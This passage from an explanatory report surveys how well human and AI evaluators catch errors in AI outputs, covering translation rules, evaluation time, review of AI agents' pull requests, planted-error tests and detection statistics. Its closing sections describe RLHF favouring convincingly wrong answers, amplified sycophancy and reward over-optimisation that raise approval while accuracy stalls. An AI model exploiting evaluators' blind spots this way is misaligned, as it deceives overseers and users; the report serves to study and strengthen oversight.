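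One example asks for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The word "men's" implies that the nurses are men, so the rule forbids *sestra*, a female nurse, and similar words. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*. The Czech is otherwise fluent, so a rater who reads quickly could give it a high score, but someone who has seen the rule knows to check the word for "nurses".

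The benchmark accepts an example only if nearly all the models shown to the contributor fail it and the human translation passes. A second contributor checks that the mistake is significant and that an expert could have avoided it. The pass rates are therefore a poor measure of typical translations, and the human score of 90% to nearly 100% is high by design. On a selection of 911 hard examples, the best of 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which AI model checked the translations. Models released since may do better.

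Zouhar and colleagues also had six AI judges score the translations without rules. The material had been chosen because machines get it wrong, yet all six judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher average score than the human translations.

Human raters did better, but they also benefited from the rules. In a smaller test, 22 people fluent in both languages rated translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

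| Translation | Score without rules | Score with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The gap between the human translations and Gemini's grew from 4.4 points to 22.7, although the translations and the raters were the same. A gap of 4.4 points could have looked like a tie in a smaller study. The ranking of the systems did not change, so raters can rank machines correctly and still greatly underestimate the gap between the best one and a careful human translator.

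Errors that raters had missed account for only part of the change. Some raters may have noticed a mistake the first time but considered it minor until they learned from a rule that it mattered. The human translations also gained 9.4 points. Raters may at first have mistaken some correct choices for errors, but the rules may also have led them to favour the human version, since the same contributor wrote the rules and the translations. Zouhar and colleagues could test this by asking someone else to write the rules, or by showing some raters irrelevant ones.

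Models also passed far more of the examples when they saw the rules, on average 90% compared with 7% without them. When they had to write their own rules before translating, they passed only 13%. They can usually avoid a mistake once someone has described it, but they seldom anticipate it.

Checking translations against the rules costs about a dollar per thousand examples, so a developer can repeat the test for every new model. Finding the failures took more work. Contributors made about ten attempts for each valid example, and they could write a rule only for a mistake they recognised. A translation can satisfy every rule and still contain an error that nobody thought to describe.

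## Time per evaluation

Annotation software usually logs how long each judgement takes, so time per evaluation takes almost no extra effort to collect and is available before release. It is an ambiguous sign, because evaluators take longer when errors get subtler and they keep looking, but speed up when they give up and approve the output. If some evaluators slow down and others speed up, the average may not change.

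### Why time rises and falls

The average time per evaluation can change even when evaluators are as careful as before. Someone who gives an approve-or-reject verdict can stop at the first serious error but has to read everything before approving. Suppose a rejection takes 2 minutes and an approval takes 5. In the running example, evaluators reject 31% of the older model's outputs and 14.5% of the newer one's, so the average time rises from 4.1 to 4.6 minutes. A manager could mistake the increase for extra care, although the evaluators now catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. If they had kept catching 80%, the average would still have risen to 4.4 minutes.

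Time per evaluation may fall as models improve, because evaluators who mark every error have fewer to mark. Practice also makes people faster. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which raters mark each error in a translation as major or minor, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Raters sped up by about 0.17 seconds with each passage. At that rate, they would be 17 seconds faster after a hundred passages, which is half the typical time of 34 seconds per passage. Better tools can also save time. Riley and colleagues found that translators worked 2% to 12% faster when they started from an AI's error marks.

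The figures also depend on how researchers calculate them. Kocmi and colleagues used medians because raters take breaks, some of them hours long. The median over all judgements was 29 seconds, while the average of the raters' own medians was 34. Individual times are also noisy. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), the time spent on a passage had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the number of errors marked in it, and 0.16 to 0.30 with its length.

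Time becomes informative when combined with the share of errors that evaluators catch:

| | Evaluators catch as many errors as before, or more | Evaluators catch a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| Time rises | Errors are subtler, but a longer search still finds them | Errors are too subtle even for a longer search |
| Time falls | Practice, better tools or plainer errors | Evaluators give up and approve |

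A count of errors found can't replace that share, because the count also falls when the model makes fewer errors. In the running example, the count falls from 24 to 6 per hundred outputs. The newer model makes half as many errors, so the count would have fallen to 12 even with equally good evaluators. Having different people judge the same outputs avoids this problem, because the number of errors is then fixed.

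### The English–Russian re-annotation

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compared the original ratings of English–Russian translations from the WMT24 contest with ratings from two new groups. The comparison covered 497 passages with eight translations of each, one by a person and seven by the top-rated machines.

The first group were in-house raters, native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a translation degree or experience. They used the contest's method, which Kocmi and colleagues had tested. The second group were 13 professional translators who had passed editing tests and interviews. They worked without time pressure and used a new protocol called RATE, in which raters record each error's type and its severity from 1 to 5, and give separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

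| | Original campaign | In-house raters, same method | Expert translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated passage | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by errors marked | 4 | 5 | 8 |

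The experts' total also includes 0.33 negligible errors per passage. In the last two rows, systems share a group if their scores do not differ significantly, so eight groups means the raters could tell all eight systems apart. The original ratings put seven of the eight systems in one group by overall score.

The 34-second figure probably did not come from the English–Russian campaign. It matches the figure Kocmi and colleagues reported for a trial with English–German translations, and Popov and colleagues break down their own raters' times by type of text but not this figure. The elevenfold difference in time between the original raters and the experts is therefore a rough estimate. The error counts do come from the English–Russian ratings.

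The extra time seems to have brought diminishing returns. The in-house raters spent about 1.9 minutes more per passage than the original raters and marked 2.7 more errors, or one for every 42 extra seconds. The experts spent another 3.9 minutes and marked 1.3 more errors, or one for every three extra minutes. Almost none of these additional errors were major.

Some of the additional marks may reflect stricter standards or different tastes, since fluency problems made up 42% of the experts' marks. The experts also marked only 65% of the errors the in-house raters had marked, not much more than the 59% overlap between pairs of in-house raters. The experts may have missed the rest or decided they were not errors.

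Popov and colleagues also report that the experts found 90% of the errors from the original campaign. This is probably an overestimate, because their formula counts a passage with no original errors as a 100% match, and the original raters marked few errors.

The experts' separate scores revealed a difference that a single score had hidden. Two machines beat the human translation on accuracy, but all seven trailed it on fluency:

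| | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

Dubformer's translation comes first if accuracy makes up more than about 51% of the total score, and the human translation comes first if accuracy makes up less. The experts therefore did not overturn the machines' good results at WMT24, whereas earlier re-evaluations had overturned Microsoft's parity claim. They did find the machine translations less fluent, at least compared with this one human translation.

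### Skill, time or protocol

The experts differed from the original raters in skill, time and protocol, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to have the same people use every method.

The comparison between the original and in-house raters comes closer to holding the protocol constant, but the two groups still differed in both skill and time. The in-house raters also had extra examples of Russian errors and saw all eight translations of a passage at once. Seeing the translations together may have helped them, since a mistake in one is easier to notice when the others differ.

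Popov and colleagues suspect that the choice of raters matters even more than the protocol, and Kocmi and colleagues' trial supports this. Two groups who used the same method on the same translations marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage. The gap was much larger with the more detailed MQM method, where WMT's own raters marked 3.37 errors and the raters hired for the trial marked 0.53. The groups may have spent different amounts of time, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of skill either.

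In the English–Russian study, Popov and colleagues also had two more in-house raters judge every translation, for a total of three. Together, the three would have spent about 7.4 minutes on a typical passage, more than the 6.31 minutes of a single expert, but their averaged scores separated the systems into only six groups. This suggests that more total time did not make up for the differences in skill and protocol, though one person with 7.4 minutes might do better than three people who each start from the beginning.

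### Review times for AI-written code

In software projects, a developer or an AI agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. Projects record a lot of data about these reviews. The public records show when people submitted reviews and how many they wrote, but not how long they spent reading.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied 1,699 contributors to open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, launched as a preview in June 2021 with support for five programming languages. The researchers compared developers who used those languages with developers who used others, over the year before and the year after the launch. Among core developers, the quarter who had contributed most beforehand,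 reviews rose by 6.5% and submitted code changes fell by 19%.

The 6.5% refers to the number of reviews, not the hours spent on them. If core developers had a fixed amount of time for reviewing, more reviews would leave less time for each. In 2021, Copilot suggested code as people typed, so the result may not hold for agents that write whole pull requests.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

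Those hours include the time a pull request spends waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more careful. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each item. They cite a fall in comments on specific lines of code, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

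This evidence for declining care is weak, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone, but the agents may still have improved.

The wording of the comments gave no earlier warning either. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found no steady decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in technical detail.

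Other measures of effort conflict. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Reviewers may have needed more rounds because they were careful or because the code had more faults, and projects may have merged code quickly because it had few faults or because nobody checked it.

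### Approval without checking

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no record of human review for 84% of AI agents' pull requests in popular projects. These pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. The paper notes that people may have read some of this code without leaving a comment.

The problem may have become smaller since. Agarwal and colleagues, who counted only pull requests that projects had accepted, found that the share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for code written by people. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who reviewed the agent's work was the developer who had requested it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

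*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, uses interviews with 12 regular AI users to help explain why people stop checking. Repeated success made further checks seem less worthwhile. One participant examined an agent's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others kept prompting the agent and approving its actions but looked only at whether the result seemed to work. One said they might not even notice they were doing this when they were really busy.

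The same researchers then had 36 people use a coding agent for short programming tasks. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised and fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

This doesn't show that more time would have led participants to fix the defect in the other 43 cases, because the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing it, and people who noticed something odd had a reason to stay longer. Still, participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, which suggests that they also spent more time reading and thinking.

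Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. Participants relied entirely on the supplied tests in only six of the 71 cases. In another 23, they ran only generic checks, such as repeating the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. More time would help these people only if they used it to test the requirement the code had broken.

The experiment also gives some evidence that an agent's success makes people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

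### The extra-time test

A company could find out whether its evaluators need more time by giving them more time on a random sample of outputs. The evaluators and the protocol would stay the same, which was not possible in the English–Russian study.

The company would randomly assign outputs that its evaluators had already judged to other evaluators from the same pool, who would not see the first verdict. Half of these new evaluators would get the usual time, and the other half, for example, three times as long. The company would have to pay for the extra time and set a minimum time, or people may finish as quickly as before.

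How much the extra time helps depends on why evaluators miss errors. Suppose they catch a share d of errors in the usual time, and each further period of the same length lets them find the same share of the errors that remain. In k periods they catch

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

For the newer model in the running example, d is 0.40, so tripling the time raises detection to 0.78. But if evaluators always catch the same 40% of errors and can't recognise the other 60%, detection stays at 0.40 however long they look.

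The table shows what would happen to a hundred of the newer model's outputs, assuming that evaluators reject 10% of correct outputs at random in every case.

| Change from the first verdict | Usual time, errors findable | Triple time, errors findable | Triple time, missed errors unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, then rejected | 11.3 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Of these, outputs that are wrong | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0 |
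| Rejected, then approved | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Net increase in rejections | 0 | 5.8 | 0 |

The total number of changed verdicts is a poor guide because evaluators often disagree by chance. When errors can be found, about 23 verdicts per hundred change at the usual time and about 24 with triple time. The company should count changes in each direction separately. To detect a net increase of 5.8 per hundred with the usual statistical confidence, it would need to re-judge about 560 outputs with triple time, which would take as much time as 1,680 ordinary evaluations.

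Specialists should then examine the changed verdicts. Extra time may also help evaluators recognise correct outputs they would otherwise have rejected. This would lower the number of rejections and could hide an improvement in detecting errors.

In the closest existing experiment, Riley and colleagues had translators correct their own annotations, and the translators found many errors they had missed the first time. But they could see their earlier marks, which may have freed them to search the rest of the text, and no comparison group spent the same total time in one sitting.

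A large net increase in rejections, confirmed by specialists, would show that the usual time is too short. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may already catch nearly everything or may be unable to recognise the errors they miss.

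## Testing evaluators with planted errors

The extra-time test can show that evaluators miss errors, but not how many. A company that plants errors knows how many it planted, so before releasing the model it can measure the fraction that evaluators catch.

### How to run the test

Specialists take outputs that they have checked and found correct, put one error into some of them, and leave the rest alone. The company then mixes both kinds into the evaluators' normal work without saying which outputs it has altered, or how many. The detection rate d is the share of altered outputs that evaluators reject, and the false alarm rate f is the share of unaltered ones they reject. The company can't use ordinary outputs to calculate f, because some of them contain real errors.

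Evaluators should also mark what they think is wrong, because someone who rejects a tenth of all outputs at random will reject about a tenth of those with planted errors without having found any of the errors.

Planted errors should range from obvious to subtle, since an average can hide a failure at either end. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on scientific papers with 357 planted errors. The strongest reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant.

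Subtle errors take skill to write. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team.

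Someone also has to confirm that the planted errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI models to plant medical errors, such as wrong doses, in otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve clinical reviewers then examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. When an error would change neither, an evaluator who approves the answer may have noticed the error and reasonably considered it harmless.

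Planted errors can also change how evaluators behave. Epping and colleagues found that students missed half of the cancerous cells when these were rare. They also ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images people had to label showed cancerous cells. People also saw images with known answers and received feedback on those. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the known images showed cancer than when only 20% did. A company that wants to measure normal performance should plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur and give no feedback until the test is over. Otherwise, the test may make evaluators more suspicious than usual and overstate how much they catch.

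### Sensitivity and sample size

Evaluators can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more of everything. Psychologists separate the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones from the willingness to reject, using a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If evaluators reject wrong and correct outputs equally often, d′ is 0.

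Suppose evaluators catch 44% of planted errors and reject 10% of correct outputs. Then z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.13. If they became stricter but no more perceptive, and rejected 30% of correct outputs, they would catch 73% of errors, but d′ would still be 1.13. In the running example, d′ falls from 2.12 for the older model to 1.03 for the newer one.

Unlike kappa, d′ doesn't fall merely because a model makes fewer errors. But it assumes that evaluators' doubts about wrong and correct outputs follow two normal curves of equal width. If they don't, a change in how strictly evaluators judge can shift d′ somewhat.

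The number of planted errors needed depends on the acceptable margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × d(1−d) / m²

Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within ten points, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 planted errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). A margin of five points takes four times as many. A company that wants a separate detection rate for plain, moderate and subtle errors needs about 96 of each. If planted errors make up 5% of the queue, 96 of them require a queue of 1,920 outputs.

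The formula treats the verdicts as independent, but verdicts on the same error are correlated because some errors are harder than others for everyone. Ninety-six different errors, each judged once, therefore provide more information than eight errors judged by 12 people each.

### Expert ratings of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points away from the originals. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores.

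They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives the d′ of 1.13 calculated above. They caught 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

The margin of error on the 44% is somewhere between about 5.5 points, if all 312 verdicts were independent, and about 19 points, if all 12 experts reacted to each error in the same way. It is hard to state exactly because the verdicts cover only 26 planted errors.

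The test was easy in some ways, because the experts had already scored each video and the researchers had discarded planted errors that people could recognise only by using knowledge from outside the video. However, the experts' first scores were off by an average of 0.87 points, so a wrong AI score may sometimes have matched an expert's mistake.

Experts often noticed a problem without changing their own score. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who has scored a video correctly has no reason to change the score when the AI gets it wrong. But a company that recorded only the final scores would not learn that the expert had seen a problem. Evaluators should therefore report suspected errors separately from their overall verdict.

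### Missing steps in AI reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the AI output itself. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one image, a description of a social situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

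| Planted error | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: omitted step | 39% | 15.5% | 0.75 |
| Reasoning: invented detail | 66% | 15.5% | 1.44 |
| Reasoning: contradiction | 69% | 15.5% | 1.51 |
| Teaching videos: AI score wrong by 2 points | 29% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Teaching videos: AI score wrong by 4 points | 55% | 10% | 1.41 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to find. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, so some of the misses may not have been failures.

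AI reviewers have the same weakness. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

Park and colleagues also gave their task to AI models, and the results show why the detection rate alone is not enough to judge an evaluator. With a general instruction, the models found 31% of omissions at a false alarm rate of 20%. When the instruction listed the types of error, they found 79% at the same false alarm rate. When asked specifically about omissions, they found 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. As a result, d′ was lower than with the list of error types, at 1.28 compared with 1.65.

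Park and colleagues also found that people reported an error in 50% of cases when the reasoning sounded hesitant and 41% when it sounded confident, which they interpret as weaker scrutiny of confident reasoning. These percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. The confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, rather than less able to find one. Separate false alarm rates for each tone would show which happened.

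### Errors in medical text

Physicians also miss planted errors in text they would normally approve. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Edits to correct replies don't provide a comparable false alarm rate, because physicians may reword a correct reply to suit their own style.

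A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how much faulty AI advice harmed diagnoses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to a newsletter by Patel, they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the errors were in the advice for three of the six cases. If the faulty advice affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 23 points. The trial can't show how often physicians detected the errors, because about 30% of participants never consulted ChatGPT.

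People sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be easier to spot than errors of medical judgement, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft contained a real error, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

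Evaluators' instructions can also cause them to miss errors. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers and had AI graders score the answers with and without the errors, using marking schemes from medical benchmarks. The score often stayed the same, in one example even though a dose was wrong by a factor of 100. The schemes worked best when they told the grader to check the specific fact that was wrong. People who had to follow the same schemes could notice other errors but might have no way to deduct marks for them.

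### Errors from stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested whether errors become harder to detect as models improve. They had 15 AI models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check the others' answers without seeing the solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all checkers in all three subjects. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer.

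The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, which made their errors easier to spot. The stronger ones often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Checkers also accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct answers, so they may have been more lenient with any convincing solution. But leniency alone is unlikely to explain why the share of errors they caught dropped from 68% to 17%. If they had still been equally able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (the same d′), the share of correct answers they wrongly rejected would have had to fall from, for example, 20% to about 1%.

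Checking answers can therefore remove much of a stronger model's advantage. On one set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues did not test people, and there seems to be no published experiment in which the same people judged errors from weaker and stronger models, so the human evidence is indirect. Dong's experts caught fewer errors when the errors were smaller, and the radiologists and students in earlier sections missed more when targets were rarer. Errors will likely become both smaller and rarer as models improve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people readily noticed a coding agent's mistakes when a check visibly failed, but often missed hidden defects. A better agent will presumably leave fewer visible failures.

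The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues caught far fewer planted bugs than AI critics did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

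Researchers could test people directly by collecting wrong answers to the same questions from an older and a newer model, mixing each set with correct answers in the same proportion, and having the same evaluators judge all of them without knowing which model wrote them. A few dozen errors from each model would be enough to reveal a large drop in the share that evaluators catch.

### Estimating missed errors without planting any

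Two reviewers who work separately on the same outputs can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 60:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate too low, and the true total could be as high as about 70.

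The estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots. If there were another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total would be 80, with 30 still undetected, but the calculation would still give a total of 60, with ten undetected. All 12 of Dong's experts accepted a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, so no pair of them could have used this method to discover that they had missed the error.

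The estimate can fail even when reviewers have some chance of catching every error. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each of two reviewers independently catches 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and 34 of these are the same, so the estimated total is about 74. Together they have found 66, which suggests that about eight remain, but the actual number is 34, most of them hard.

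The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. If the two reviewers in the first example had only five errors in common instead of 20, the estimated total would be 240. Specialists should therefore confirm that each reported error is real before anyone calculates the total, or differences in taste will look like many missed errors.

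### Are planted errors easier than real ones?

The main objection to planted errors is that they may be easier to find than real ones, which would make evaluators look better than they are. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters examined 50 contradictions that an AI had inserted into scientific papers and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-written, and a contradiction may disrupt a passage even when a human writes it. But an evaluator could still notice the poor fit without understanding the error.

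Planted errors can be hard to find, however. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with planted bugs than with natural ones, though the comparison makes the planted bugs look harder because the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. The researchers also trained AI models to recognise altered code, and the small models struggled, so the edits left few obvious traces.

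Even a test with realistic errors can give a misleading detection rate if it includes the types of error in the wrong proportions. A test with equal numbers of Park's three types would give a detection rate of 58%. But Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that six AI models produced. If 60% of real errors are omissions and the other two types make up 20% each, the detection rate would be about 51%.

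An inaccurate detection rate matters more when someone uses it to estimate how many real errors remain. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published AI papers. It caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so the papers may contain about 263 / 0.60 = 438 mistakes. With only 90 planted mistakes, the detection rate has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so the total could be from about 380 to 530. If real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones and the checker finds only 40% of them, the total is nearly 660.

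The detection rate on artificial errors may overstate how often evaluators catch real ones. A company can reduce this problem by also replanting real errors from its newest model, including ones that evaluators approved and somebody found later. The errors that evaluators approved are probably harder to detect than average, so the detection rate on them will tend to be too low. Reporting both rates gives a plausible range for the true rate, but only for errors that people can recognise at all.

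## Human approval that rises while correctness does not

A planted-error test measures evaluators against a fixed set of mistakes. But when developers train a model on human feedback, its mistakes change, because the model learns to produce whatever people approve. A team can watch for this by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and plotting the share of each checkpoint's answers that people approve alongside the share that are correct. If approval keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, the model may be getting better at convincing people without getting better at the task.

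### What the gap measures

Approval and accuracy differ because evaluators approve some wrong answers and reject some correct ones:

approval rate − accuracy = p(1−d) − (1−p)f

This gap can stay small while evaluation gets much worse. In the running example, evaluators catch half the share of the newer model's errors that they caught of the older model's, yet the gap moves only from −1 point to +0.5. It moves so little because the newer model also makes fewer errors.

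Approval can also rise for a good reason while accuracy stays flat. If a model explains its answers more clearly, evaluators may reject fewer correct ones. A team should therefore also calculate the false acceptance rate (1−d) at each checkpoint to see whether people are approving more of the wrong answers.

### How training can favour convincing errors

RLHF relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers raters will choose. It scores each answer, and the difference between the scores gives the prediction. If raters can't tell a convincing error from a correct answer, the reward model learns to score the two alike. If the error also sounds more confident, it may get the higher score.

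In an idealised version of the training that follows, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use for their analysis, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training optimises for reward.

Suppose 50% of a model's answers to some hard questions are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Evaluators reject only the plainly wrong answers. The reward model scores correct answers 1, plainly wrong answers 0 and convincingly wrong answers 1.5.

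| Strength of optimisation (β) | Accuracy | Approval | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 62% | 82% | 47% |
| 2 | 61% | 93% | 17% |
| 4 | 40% | 99% | 1% |

Accuracy improves at first because obvious errors become rarer, then falls as convincing errors replace correct answers. Approval rises throughout. The evaluators' skill does not change, but by the end almost all of the model's errors are the kind they miss.

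This can happen without accuracy falling. If convincing errors scored 1, the same as correct answers, accuracy would reach 82% at β = 4, but evaluators would catch only 7% of the remaining errors.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the original model's answers that show the behaviour have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. They tested this on sycophancy with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the answers that agreed with the user got the higher average score.

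The reward model's preferences predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. A team can run the same check before training starts, without human evaluators, but someone needs to know in advance which bad behaviour to look for.

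### Reward over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a model's true performance changes as it is optimised against an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human labellers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

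The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the method of generating n answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed

gold score = x(a − bx)

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at x = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. More labels and larger reward models reduced the decline.

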